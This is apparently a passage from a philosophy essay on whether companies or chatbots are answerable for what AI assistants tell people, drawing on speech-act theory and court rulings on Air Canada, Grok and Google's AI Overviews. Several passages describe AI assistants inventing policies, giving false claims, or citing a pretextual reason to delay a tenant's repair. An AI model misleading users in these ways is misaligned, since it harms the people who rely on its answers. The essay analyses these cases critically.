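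Green and Michel then replace the official with machines. Their imaginary system Traffic I photographs a speeding car and posts the driver a fine in a letter that is "valid without signature". They doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has goals only in the sense that a self-service till has them. A second imaginary machine, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding and chooses between a warning and a fine. They think beliefs and objectives would best explain RobotCop's behaviour, so it could perform speech acts on behalf of the police. This conclusion is about machines that engineers could build, and Green and Michel knew of none that existed.

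The driver who gets a letter from Traffic I still has to pay, because the municipality chose the system, set the fines and sends the letters in its own name. Whether a machine has objectives therefore seems to matter for whether it performs a speech act, but much less for whether the organisation behind it is bound.

Nickel (2013) had already argued in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* that the machine supplies the content and form of a message, while a person or company supplies its force, which makes it a promise or an assertion and not just a string of words. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour and leaves the details to her because he doesn't know the brands or the price. If anyone later asks "Why did you buy whole wheat flour?", the question goes to Bart. For Nickel, a proxy relationship shows where people should direct their demands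 for justification, but the tenant can't tell this from her screen.

Nickel also explains how a machine without intentions could be insincere. Suppose a coffee chain pays the engineers of a car navigation system to send drivers past its shops. The system is supposed to give the fastest route, and its designers have deliberately made it fail to do so. The housing association would be doing something similar if it knew that the line about callouts led the assistant to cite the weather to avoid sending an engineer, and left the line in for that purpose. The mild forecast would then be an insincere reason, and the insincerity would be the association's. If nobody there had noticed the effect, the reason would be bad but hardly a lie.

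Green and Michel complain that Nickel never makes clear whether his machines perform speech acts. He says they meet his conditions to a limited or substantial degree, but one can't make a promise to a degree. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give a more definite answer for language models. They hold that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model with further training for correctness may meet it but still can't be sanctioned, so it doesn't assert. But people can use it to generate proxy assertions of their own.

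These three accounts disagree about what the model does, but all allow its output to commit someone else. So they are compatible with much of the participant view, which denies that the model has commitments but says little against assigning them to its owner. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues against all three that users can't help attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself.

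Nickel argues for assigning responsibility to the company. He thinks it absurd to hold a computer to its promises, and says we may need to assign the responsibility elsewhere so that somebody is responsible. By Darwall's standard, that is the wrong kind of reason. The better argument is that the association chose to have the assistant answer its tenants. It already owed them repairs, and it can't shed that duty by changing who answers them.

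### Where authorisation ends

In Nickel's example, Bart answers for the flour "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". Nickel doesn't say what happens if she comes home with something other than flour. An adult proxy can also exceed her authority. A council's press officer would do so if she announced that the council was abolishing parking charges because she had always disliked them.

On Green and Michel's account, the proxy's words count as the principal's when they fall within commitments the principal already has. This works well for fines and tax bills, but less well for a language model, which can invent a policy as fluently as it repeats an existing one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, disowned a policy that its support bot had invented. The bot was therefore not enacting any commitment the company already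 had. But customers had asked the company's support desk a question, and they had no way of seeing that the answer went beyond what the bot was authorized to say.

The law of agency in English-speaking countries deals with human versions of this problem through apparent authority. A representative who goes beyond his instructions can still bind a company if the company's own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that he had the power. The tenant could reasonably believe the housing association's assistant if it offered her an engineer tonight, even if the association had meant to keep that decision for its staff, but not if it offered her a year without rent. Her belief has to rest on how the association presented the assistant to her, so a private line in the system prompt makes no difference.

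The assistant's reasons are harder to attribute to the association than its offers are. Suppose the association's published schedule allows six days for repairs that aren't urgent. If this repair isn't urgent, the offer of a visit in six days falls within the association's existing commitments. But nobody at the association has ever formed a view on whether eight degrees is mild, so the assistant has given a reason for the association's decision that the association never had.

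It seems too generous to respond that the association is committed only to the decision and may defend it however it likes. An organisation that sets up a speaker to explain its decisions has authorised it to give reasons, and the tenant has to decide what to do based on the reason she gets. If the reason is the weather, she can reply that there is a newborn, but that reply misses the point if the reason is the cost of callouts, and she should complain about the budget instead. Green and Michel present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so their account allows the association to be bound by a new reason. The association would then have to defend that reason or disavow it, as Hubbs requires of the thief, and if it disavowed the reason, it would need another one for the decision.

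Apologies may be a limit to this view. Green and Michel point out that a sincere apology requires regret, so a machine without feelings can only apologise insincerely. But when a railway company apologises for a late train, passengers don't suppose that the company feels regret, and they don't usually treat the announcement as a lie. They take it as an admission that the company owed them better service. The assistant can convey such an admission for the association, even if neither of them feels anything.

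### How a company can hold a commitment

All this assumes that an organisation can have commitments, but Butlin and Viebahn speak of proxy assertions on behalf of human agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue against the sceptical view that "the association promised" is only shorthand for what some of its staff promised. Their case rests on a problem that arises when a group tries to reach consistent judgements by majority vote.

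Suppose the association's board has three members. They agree that the association should send an engineer tonight if and only if a cold flat is dangerous for a newborn and an engineer is available.

| Board member | Is a cold flat dangerous for a newborn? | Is an engineer available? | Should the association send one tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
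| Tenants' representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Arguing with a board that simply reported its majorities would be useless, because the tenant could show that it was committed to sending an engineer and the board couldn't respond. To avoid this, the board might vote only on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow. It would then be committed to sending an engineer even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its judgements consistent over time must sometimes hold judgements that most of its members don't share, so we can't infer the group's commitments from theirs.

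In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. He argues that suitably organised companies meet all three. A housing association can consider the risk to a newborn, record a decision about it and tell the repairs team to carry it out. It can also meet the participant view's requirements for a speaker, because it keeps records of what it has told people, hears challenges through a complaints panel, and can withdraw a claim and write to everybody who relied on it.

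This answers the sceptic about organisations but leaves a gap in the case for proxy speech. List and Pettit show that a board can be committed to something through its own procedures, but no vote or other procedure of the association's board produced the mild forecast. The association's commitment to that reason must therefore depend, after all, on its decision to authorise the assistant to speak for it.

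### Three things a company may owe

When a model gives somebody a bad reason, the company may have to treat the words as its own and either honour them or retract them. It may be liable for a defective product. Or it may have a duty to give reasons, so that the person affected can demand that the company defend what it did. These obligations are easy to confuse because a single bad reply can create all of them.

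The manufacturer of the tenant's boiler can be liable for a faulty valve even though there is no statement for it to stand behind. If the assistant is like the valve, the association or the AI company might have to pay for the damage it does, though neither would have asserted that the repair could wait. On the other hand, the association could stand behind the assistant's offer by sending an engineer on the promised day and still refuse to tell the tenant why she had to wait. It could even pay her compensation on condition that she stopped asking, and she would still not have the answer she was owed.

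### The Air Canada decision

Courts have mostly considered whether companies are responsible for their chatbots' words. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the policy didn't apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and was refused. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

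Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. The quoted phrase is his description of what the defence implied, though it has since become famous as the defence itself. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

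He found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the tribunal thought the bereavement fares would have cost. That is roughly the refund Moffatt would have received if the chatbot had been right, so although the claim was for negligence, the result was much the same as holding the airline to its word.

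The case closely resembles one that Nickel imagined eleven years earlier, in which an airline disowns agreements made by its ticketing system because they didn't reflect the company's intentions. It also goes further than Green and Michel's conditions, since the airline had to pay even though the chatbot had contradicted its policy. But the decision is weak support for a theory of proxy speech. Rivers compared the chatbot to a web page rather than a spokesperson, and a company can be responsible for a web page without anyone thinking that the page speaks for it. Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot, so nobody established how it worked, and a chatbot from November 2022 may well not have used a language model. The decision is also a small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow, and Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt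 v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other legal scholars written within a week of the ruling.

Air Canada did have to give reasons for its legal position, and Rivers repeatedly counted it against the airline when it didn't. For instance, it hadn't explained why customers should trust the linked page over the chatbot. But the airline never had to explain why the chatbot had told a grieving customer something false, and it could pay the $812.02 without finding out.

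### The German rulings

German courts have addressed more directly whether a chatbot's words are the company's own. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a user on the social network X a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any such money. In September LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, prohibited xAI from repeating the claim about Campact, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. xAI had the chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true.

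The court rejected the idea that readers would discount a statement because an AI had written it. It thought readers would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. It held that xAI was answerable for the statements because it operated the account, and that xAI had at any rate adopted them as its own by presenting them there. German law has long used this idea of adoption against people who publish other people's claims. The court spent only two sentences on it, in a preliminary order made without an oral hearing. The legal database that carries the order lists its finality as unknown, and Heise's news report *LG Hamburg* also describes a temporary injunction.

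Another regional court, in Munich, gave a much fuller argument in a case about the "AI Overviews" that Google places above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies complained that searching for their online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's own autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The overview connected the publishers with other firms, but none of the linked pages did. The first source listed didn't mention the publishers.

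Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026 the court largely ruled against it. The court found that the overview was an evaluation of its sources in its own words and under its own headings, and that it included claims that weren't in them. Google alone could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the output with the linked pages. The court also held that people are not normally freed from liability for a statement because others can check it. It cited readers who see only the front page of a newspaper, and said the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them.

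The court also observed that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. Darwall would not accept that as a reason for holding Google answerable. But the court did not need that reason, because it had already found that the statements were Google's own.

None of these rulings comes closer to proxy speech than this one. A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault, so the court could attribute the words to Google without finding that anyone there had intended them. According to Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect*, the court also gave the overviews less free-speech protection because they were "the result of an algorithm" and not an expression of personal conviction. Google was therefore bound by a statement that expressed nobody's belief.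 This is what one would expect on Brandom's account, where a claim's consequences for the speaker are what count, though it would be odd if making a claim meant reporting one's beliefs.

The injunction is temporary. Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, an article from the Russian outlet RT that Texas Guardian reposted.

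### The Starbuck case and California's statute

In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over statements its AI tools generated about him. On 24 July 2026, Google failed to get the case dismissed, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. Google must now defend the suit, and no court has yet found it liable.

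American public figures who sue for defamation generally have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. This requirement is awkward for proxy speech, because a company's model can make a statement that nobody at the company has seen. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses a theory of Starbuck's for proving malice, which Calvert calls "sensational", that relies on incriminating statements a chatbot allegedly made about its maker. Even if Google speaks through its chatbot, the chatbot's statements about Google shouldn't be treated as a confession. Authority to answer the public's questions doesn't include authority to make admissions about the company's state of mind, just as a ticket clerk couldn't make such admissions for an airline's directors. Starbuck also complains that the tools produce false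 statements, so it is odd to rely on those tools for evidence of malice.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through the bill AB 316, bars a different defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains the concern that learning systems can behave in ways their makers and users don't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

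The statute does little more than remove an excuse. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or were less at fault than another party. If a baby in Sacramento fell ill in a cold flat, the landlord could not argue that the assistant acted independently, but it could argue that no landlord would have expected the assistant to overlook a newborn. The statute also doesn't make the assistant's words the landlord's own or oblige the landlord to give the parents a reason. It concerns harm, and would apply equally to a robot that never used language.

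### What developers' own documents say

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants them to have. In it, Anthropic describes itself as the company ultimately responsible for Claude. It also says that operators, the businesses that build services on Claude, take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept its usage policies, and it asks Claude to take ownership of its own mistakes. Anthropic thus uses the language of responsibility for itself, operators and Claude, but the constitution does not settle which of them has made a claim when Claude gives a customer a reason.

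OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that deploy a model, and those above the user's. This ranking determines which instructions the model should follow, but doesn't directly assign responsibility for what the model says. It is still relevant because neither OpenAI nor the business fully controls the model's answers. A housing association, for example, can tell an OpenAI model to discuss only repairs with tenants, but can't override OpenAI's fundamental rules.

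The terms of use have a more defensive purpose. OpenAI's terms that took effect in December 2024 made users responsible for their content, including the model's output, and warned that the output could be wrong and might not represent OpenAI's views. Anthropic's commercial terms have required business customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose, and to warn their own users against relying on factual claims without checking them. A developer can therefore accept ultimate responsibility for a model in one document and decline to vouch for its sentences in another. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can be responsible for a product without being responsible for every use of it.

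Contracts can divide the cost of a mistake between the companies that sign them, but they have less effect on people who didn't sign. The tenant has made no agreement with the developer, and Campact did not have to be a customer of xAI to be harmed by what Grok wrote. Even a warning that the tenant does see has limited force. If the association adds to every reply that it doesn't vouch for the contents, the reply becomes something like "Your repair can wait six days, but we don't stand behind that", which is close to Moore's sentence about the rain. How far such disclaimers would protect a company in court remains open. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but lost that argument because it never produced the relevant ones.

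### Developer or deployer

The philosophers who defend proxy speech disagree about whose speech it is. Green and Michel credit Nickel with the idea that machines speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and in their summary they call machines proxies for their "human creators". Yet their RobotCop speaks for the police department that deployed it, not for the firm that built it. Nickel allows that the speech may be the designer's, the deployer's or nobody's, and suggests assigning responsibility to whoever deploys the system.

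The legal cases hardly test whether the model speaks for the company that developed it or the company that deployed it. In Hamburg and Munich, the same company, or group of companies, had developed the AI and offered it to the public. The tribunal in British Columbia considered only the airline and did not ask who had made its chatbot. California's statute covers both developers and users and leaves them free to blame each other.

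In the boiler case, the association used its prompt to give the assistant its task and tell it to keep callouts down. Suppose the idea that eight degrees is mild came from the developer's training, and the association neither wrote it nor knew about it. The reason then comes from the developer, even though the decision it supports comes from the association.

Someone can be the source of a reason without being the speaker. A human clerk may have learnt at college that eight degrees is mild, but when he tells the tenant so on the landlord's behalf, the college hasn't told her anything. It had no dealings with her and didn't know that its lesson would be used in a decision about her boiler. The same is true of the developer. The association invited her to use the assistant, presented its replies as replies from her landlord and owes her the repair. If anyone has asserted that the repair can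 wait, the association has, and she can demand that it defend the weather as a reason or find a better one.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because the association could ask a clerk what he had learnt and correct him, but may be unable to discover where the model's reason came from or stop it from recurring. That is a reason to demand more from the developer, which could owe the association a working product and an honest account of the product's faults, but it doesn't show that the developer was speaking to the tenant. Organisations regularly adopt words they didn't write, such as a lawyer's standard letter, and can't escape a commitment by saying they didn't understand part of the text.

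The answer changes when there is no separate deployer. If the tenant asks a developer's own chatbot whether a newborn can sleep in an unheated flat, the developer is the only company offering her the service. The Munich court's reasoning would count against the developer, since it provides the AI and controls the algorithms. But the developer has no tenancy with her and no duty to repair her boiler, and it may have told her in advance that the replies don't represent its views. It could have to withdraw a false claim about infant safety without owing her any justification for what happens to her heating. Only the landlord, who has said nothing in this version of the case, owes her that justification.

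## The view that the model itself must carry some responsibility

If a developer's chatbot misinforms the tenant about infant safety, the developer may have to withdraw the claim, but it isn't obvious that anyone owes her a personal defence of it. Löhr argues that conversations with chatbots are full of obligations like the duty to defend a claim, and that the company often isn't the one that owes them. He thinks the chatbot is the natural candidate, even though it doesn't meet the usual conditions for being responsible.

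### Obligations to a particular hearer

A responsibility gap is a case where people rightly look for someone to hold responsible but no candidate fits. The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to the problem in 2004 with the example of an office lift that learns from traffic patterns how to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer points out that the lift has been changing its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could predict or control what it did. People usually aren't blamed for what they could neither foresee nor control.

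Critics reply that the executive was just unlucky. Löhr thinks that this reply, whatever its merits for lifts, fails for speech. His argument runs as follows:

1. An assertion, a promise or an order creates obligations between its speaker and a particular hearer.
2. People can make sense of a sophisticated chatbot's output only by describing it as assertions, promises and so on.
3. So somebody must owe the hearer those obligations.
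4. For many of the outputs, neither the company nor any other human owes them.
5. The chatbot can't owe them either, on our present concept of responsibility.
6. So either the chatbot isn't speaking after all, or we should widen the concept to include it.

The obligations are second-personal in Darwall's sense. If a man tells you that the bank is open on Sundays and it turns out to be shut, he answers to you but not to a passer-by. A drunk driver, by contrast, answers to the whole community as well as to the person he hits.

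This is also why Löhr rejects talk of bad luck. We can describe everything the lift did without blaming anyone. But when a chatbot says that a film starts at eight, or promises to be more careful about the time, he thinks we can hardly describe what happened without attributing the claim or the promise to somebody. There is no promise unless somebody is obliged to keep it.

### Where the company and the chatbot come apart

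The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Löhr defends with an imaginary product called Alexa 2.0. It runs the appliances in its owner's home and keeps her company. The manual warns that it is a learning system that may need a year to adapt to her, and that she can return it only after using it for a year.

If she tells Alexa to order chocolate and socks arrive, Amazon owes her the apology, because her contract is with Amazon and Alexa only passed on the order. Löhr accepts the proxy account in this case, and also for the simpler voice assistants that people already use to shop.

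In Löhr's example, Alexa tells a user that the sun is shining when it isn't. Löhr says it would be inappropriate for her to hold Amazon responsible or resent the engineers, because Amazon sold her a device that learns and can fairly ask her to give it time. The same applies if she told Alexa to switch on the oven at exactly six and it is still cold when she gets home. If technicians find no fault, they will tell her that Alexa sometimes makes mistakes and has to learn from them. If the mistakes continue after the learning period, Amazon will be liable for a defective product, but it will have broken a promise about the product in general, not one about switching on the oven that evening.

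In another case, Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, then doesn't. When the owner asks why, Amazon can check whether the program is working properly, but it can't tell why the program failed to place this order. This case is the closest to the tenant's, and it is less persuasive than Löhr suggests, because someone can owe a reason she can't give, as the research-group leader did when her AI secretary kept turning a student away.

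A more general objection to the appeal to learning is that learning may excuse the learner, but it doesn't excuse whoever put the learner to work. A trainee clerk also learns on the job. The landlord who employs him can't predict each thing he will say, and nobody can force him to learn faster. But if in his first week he tells a tenant something false about her repair, the landlord still has to put it right, and would get little sympathy for telling her to wait a year.

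### Whether the chatbot is still learning

Löhr says that existing chat apps already adapt to their users "by adjusting their networks". That is a poor description of the assistants that large companies generally deploy in 2026. A customer's conversations don't change the weights of the model she is talking to, and what looks like learning usually comes from a memory store. Every so often the developer replaces the whole model with a newer one, which may have been trained partly on old conversations.

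Under these conditions the technicians' excuse would be false. A model with fixed weights that overlooked the oven tonight is no less likely to overlook it next year, unless somebody changes something. The owner can add a note to its memory, but only the company can rewrite the system prompt, repair the software that sets the timer or install a different model. In the weather case, a model's training can't include today's weather, so the model has to get it from another source, normally a forecasting service that the company chose to connect.

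Responsibility doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact event. Random sampling makes individual replies unpredictable even when the weights are fixed, and no developer can read every reply in advance. But a landlord who knows that the assistant misjudges one repair in two hundred can foresee that some tenant will wait too long, though not which one. And because the weights don't change after release, the developer can test the same model it sells, which the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not do.

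The difference between a product and a claim still stands. Suppose a company accurately advertises a chatbot as right 99 times in 100. The hundredth user has a product that works as advertised, but the chatbot has told her something false. If her only relationship is with a seller who guaranteed the average, the seller has kept its word. On Löhr's first premise, though, whoever told her the falsehood owes her an apology or an excuse, and a guarantee of the average provides neither. This problem doesn't depend on learning, and disclaimers that pass the risk of relying on an output to the user make it worse.

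Courts can close this gap, and to some extent they have. The tribunal made Air Canada pay Moffatt because its chatbot had told him something false. Löhr could reply that there must have been a gap for a legal rule to fill. Still, that chatbot was talking about Air Canada's own fares. His argument is more plausible for the statement about sunshine, because Amazon doesn't control the weather and has no duty to tell anyone about it. So the argument is weak for the housing association, which owes the tenant a repair, and stronger for the maker of a companion that talks to its owner all day about everything.

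### Pretending that the chatbot speaks

The second step is also open to doubt, because people often describe things in terms they don't mean literally. Mallory (2023) develops this thought into a theory in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. He begins with the main philosophical accounts of what gives words their meaning. Some require the speaker to stand in the right causal or social relation to the things she talks about. Others require her to intend to communicate, or to follow a convention that she could have chosen not to follow. Mallory thinks that current chatbots fail all of these tests and that their outputs are therefore literally meaningless. Yet people use chatbots and learn from them, and he doesn't believe that all these people are confused.

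His explanation is based on make-believe. When children pretend the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. A prop needn't be made for the purpose. An actor stabbing Caesar can use a banana as the knife. The text on a chatbot's screen is likewise a prop in a game where a character is talking. Some games also teach the players about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by briefly pretending that Italy is a boot.

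Mallory tests the idea on a famous story about ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory doubts this. If the secretary had really believed that somebody was in the machine, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more probably like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies and would rather not have a colleague watching.

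If Mallory is right, the way people describe chatbots doesn't create any obligations. Within the game, the chatbot has promised to buy the new product and owes an apology. Outside it, someone owes the user something only if there is a separate reason, such as a contract. A casino chip is a piece of plastic that players treat as money, and it is worth money because the casino will redeem it. The association can likewise honour the assistant's pretend offer by sending a real engineer. Löhr worries that if chatbots didn't speak, we would have no language for what they do. Mallory would answer that we can keep using the language we have, as we do when we say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

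The theory fits the tenant less well than it fits the secretary. Mallory allows that people can go along with the fiction for practical reasons, such as buying a ticket online, and not only for fun. But the tenant didn't ask for a character's view of the weather, and her landlord invited her to treat the reply as the landlord's own. If the landlord later explained that the mild forecast had been part of a game, she could fairly object that nobody had told her so.

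### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that the make-believe view treats a chatbot as no different from a pocket calculator. Mallory more or less accepts this, since he thinks that chatbots, like video-game characters since Pac-Man, have become more convincing without becoming any more real. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots differ from calculators more deeply than that, because developers can train them so that their outputs have the function of being true. Chatbots can also switch between stating, asking, warning and storytelling, and to an impressive degree they defend, explain and retract what they have said and avoid contradicting it.

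Williams and Bayne also find the case against chatbot assertion weighty. Asserting seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of other people's minds, and the right relation to the norms of the practice. They escape the dilemma by denying that a speaker must either meet all these conditions or not be asserting at all. When a parent asks what a toddler did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She meets some of the conditions, and those only partly, much as a child who manages three steps holding on to a chair can partly walk. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a toddler's.

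Williams and Bayne draw some of their support from research on what happens inside language models. In two models from Meta's LLaMA family, researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Todd and colleagues found other internal states that seem to stand for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and could start or stop the task by intervening on those states. Both kinds of state play part of the role of beliefs and intentions, and Williams and Bayne rightly claim no more than that.

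Williams and Bayne concede that models' reasoning about other minds was brittle when they wrote. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) treats this kind of weakness as decisive. It argues that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, that language models can't learn causal relations, and that they therefore can't perform speech acts. The claim about causal relations rests on the views of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and anyone who thinks that models can learn some causal relations from text will reject the argument at that step. The last step also sets a high bar for speech acts. Williams and Bayne point out that children under three arguably can't reason about other people's mental states, and that adults in ordinary conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts. If speech acts need a full theory of mind, much of what a two-year-old and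 her mother say to each other doesn't count as speech acts.

Green and Michel object to Nickel that nobody can make a promise to a degree, and the same objection applies here. Williams and Bayne answer it by looking at how the capacity to assert develops. Unless a child gains that capacity overnight, there must be an intermediate period that needs a name.

Proto-assertion is a claim about speech, not about who owes what to whom. The way people treat children suggests that different parties can hold different obligations, which makes more sense than giving the model a fraction of one. A mother will ask her three-year-old how the child knows the cat is outside, and will expect her to change her mind when the cat walks in. But the mother won't leave the house on the child's word that the oven is off, and if she does, she is responsible for any fire. By analogy, the tenant might reasonably expect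 the assistant to give its grounds and correct itself, while somebody else is responsible for letting people rely on it.

Williams and Bayne themselves doubt that a company can fill that role through proxy speech. They say there is often no person or organisation that a general-purpose chatbot clearly speaks for. Where there is one, the proxy either reads from a script or has the freedom to interpret what its principal thinks. A script reader seems too passive to be a model for an advanced chatbot, and an interpreter makes claims of her own, which brings back the doubts about whether a chatbot can do that. This is a good objection to the idea that proxy speech explains what the chatbot is doing. It is weaker against the claim that the association is answerable, since authorising the assistant commits the association whichever kind of proxy the assistant is.

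### Responsibility in a limited sense

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, goes further than Williams and Bayne and argues that people can hold machines responsible. Löhr cites him as having made a similar proposal to widen the concept. Tigard's argument covers artificial systems in general, including weapons and medical devices. He looks for general ways to hold very different things responsible, including ways to sanction them. He admits the result falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to one another, and he thinks sanctions would be less likely to work on a system that had overtaken people in general intelligence.

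Tigard's case depends on whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. On one view, facts about a person make her responsible, and other people's reactions are correct when they match those facts. On the other, our practice of reacting to one another comes first, and being responsible means having a place in that practice. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard calls these views extremes and suspects that most philosophers hold some mixture. But he gives priority to our attitudes and practices, and stresses that they can adapt. He says AI is too different in kind from us to bear the same sorts of responsibility, though our moral communities now contain artificial agents.

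Putting practice first makes it hard to explain how blame can be mistaken. If colleagues blame a man for ignoring their messages and then learn that he was unconscious in hospital, they conclude that he was never responsible, not that he stopped being responsible when they found out. A defender of the practice can reply that it includes rules about excuses, which the colleagues had misapplied. But few such rules are settled for machines. Somebody would have to decide what they should be, and the obvious way is to ask what would be useful. Darwall's objection then applies, because the usefulness of treating a machine as responsible doesn't show that it owes anybody anything. Tigard acknowledges that some philosophers will find an account based on consequences unsatisfying for much this reason.

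He also considers the comparison with companies, which we fine even though they hardly seem able to respond as a guilty person would. The comparison only partly supports his case, because a housing association has procedures for acting on the tenant's complaint, while the running model can often do no more than revise its reply.

### The computer as scapegoat

The main objection to this view is political. If people accept that a machine can be responsible, companies will have something to blame. Nissenbaum (1996) warned early on, in *Accountability in a computerized society*, that computers would erode accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers to accountability she identified. With "many hands", so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to trace a harm to any of them.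 With "bugs", developers shrug off errors as something all software has. People use the computer as a scapegoat when they blame it as though it were a moral actor. Under "ownership without liability", companies keep the rights to their software but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what it does.

Nissenbaum worried that after a harm nobody would answer for it, sometimes because people were honestly puzzled and sometimes because it suited them. Löhr's Alexa 2.0 case fits this worry well. The technicians find nothing wrong and explain that Alexa makes mistakes, which treats errors as unavoidable. The manual makes the buyer wait a year before she can return the device, which lets Amazon own the product without being liable for it. Löhr takes these as reasons why Amazon isn't responsible. Nissenbaum would surely see them as excuses, and a reader who has just seen Air Canada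 try something similar may agree with her.

Defenders of machine responsibility reply that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and either could save him, but both stay in their chairs, neither is only half responsible because the other also did nothing. Cooper and colleagues' own framework allows for this. Everyone whose faulty action contributed to a harm may have to account for it, and an institution may also designate people who weren't directly at fault, for instance because they can explain what happened. Holding the model responsible therefore needn't excuse the association.

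When a harm happens only because two people were both careless, each may have contributed less than someone who caused it alone, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes each less responsible. The boiler delay might be such a case, if it took both the line about callouts and a bad judgement by the model. But the association also chose to let the model make the judgement, so the model's part in the delay doesn't make the association less responsible. Compensation, unlike responsibility, does have to be divided into shares, since the payments should add up to what the victim lost, but a model has no money and so can't reduce what anyone else owes.

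This answers the objection as a point of logic but does not refute it as a prediction. Companies gain if the public thinks of responsibility as a fixed quantity, whether or not it is one, and they would find it attractive to announce that "the assistant has taken responsibility for its error". Anyone who wants to hold models responsible therefore needs a rule that a model's responsibility is never a defence for anyone else. California's statute contains something close to that rule for harms, but not for reasons. Tigard sees no conflict between his view and Nissenbaum's remedies, which were an explicit standard of care for software makers and strict liability, under which producers pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault.

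Löhr can't use the reply so easily. His argument depends on the company owing the hearer nothing for the false remark about the sun, because otherwise there is no gap for the chatbot to fill. If Amazon shares the responsibility, we already know how to hold one of the responsible parties to account, and the case for widening the concept becomes less urgent. If Amazon doesn't share it, only the chatbot is left to blame, which is the outcome Nissenbaum feared. Tigard's view and the graded view of assertion don't face this choice, since neither depends on excusing the company. On either view, the association could owe the tenant a full defence of the six-day wait, and she could also expect the assistant to correct what it had told her.

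## Whether answering requires something to lose

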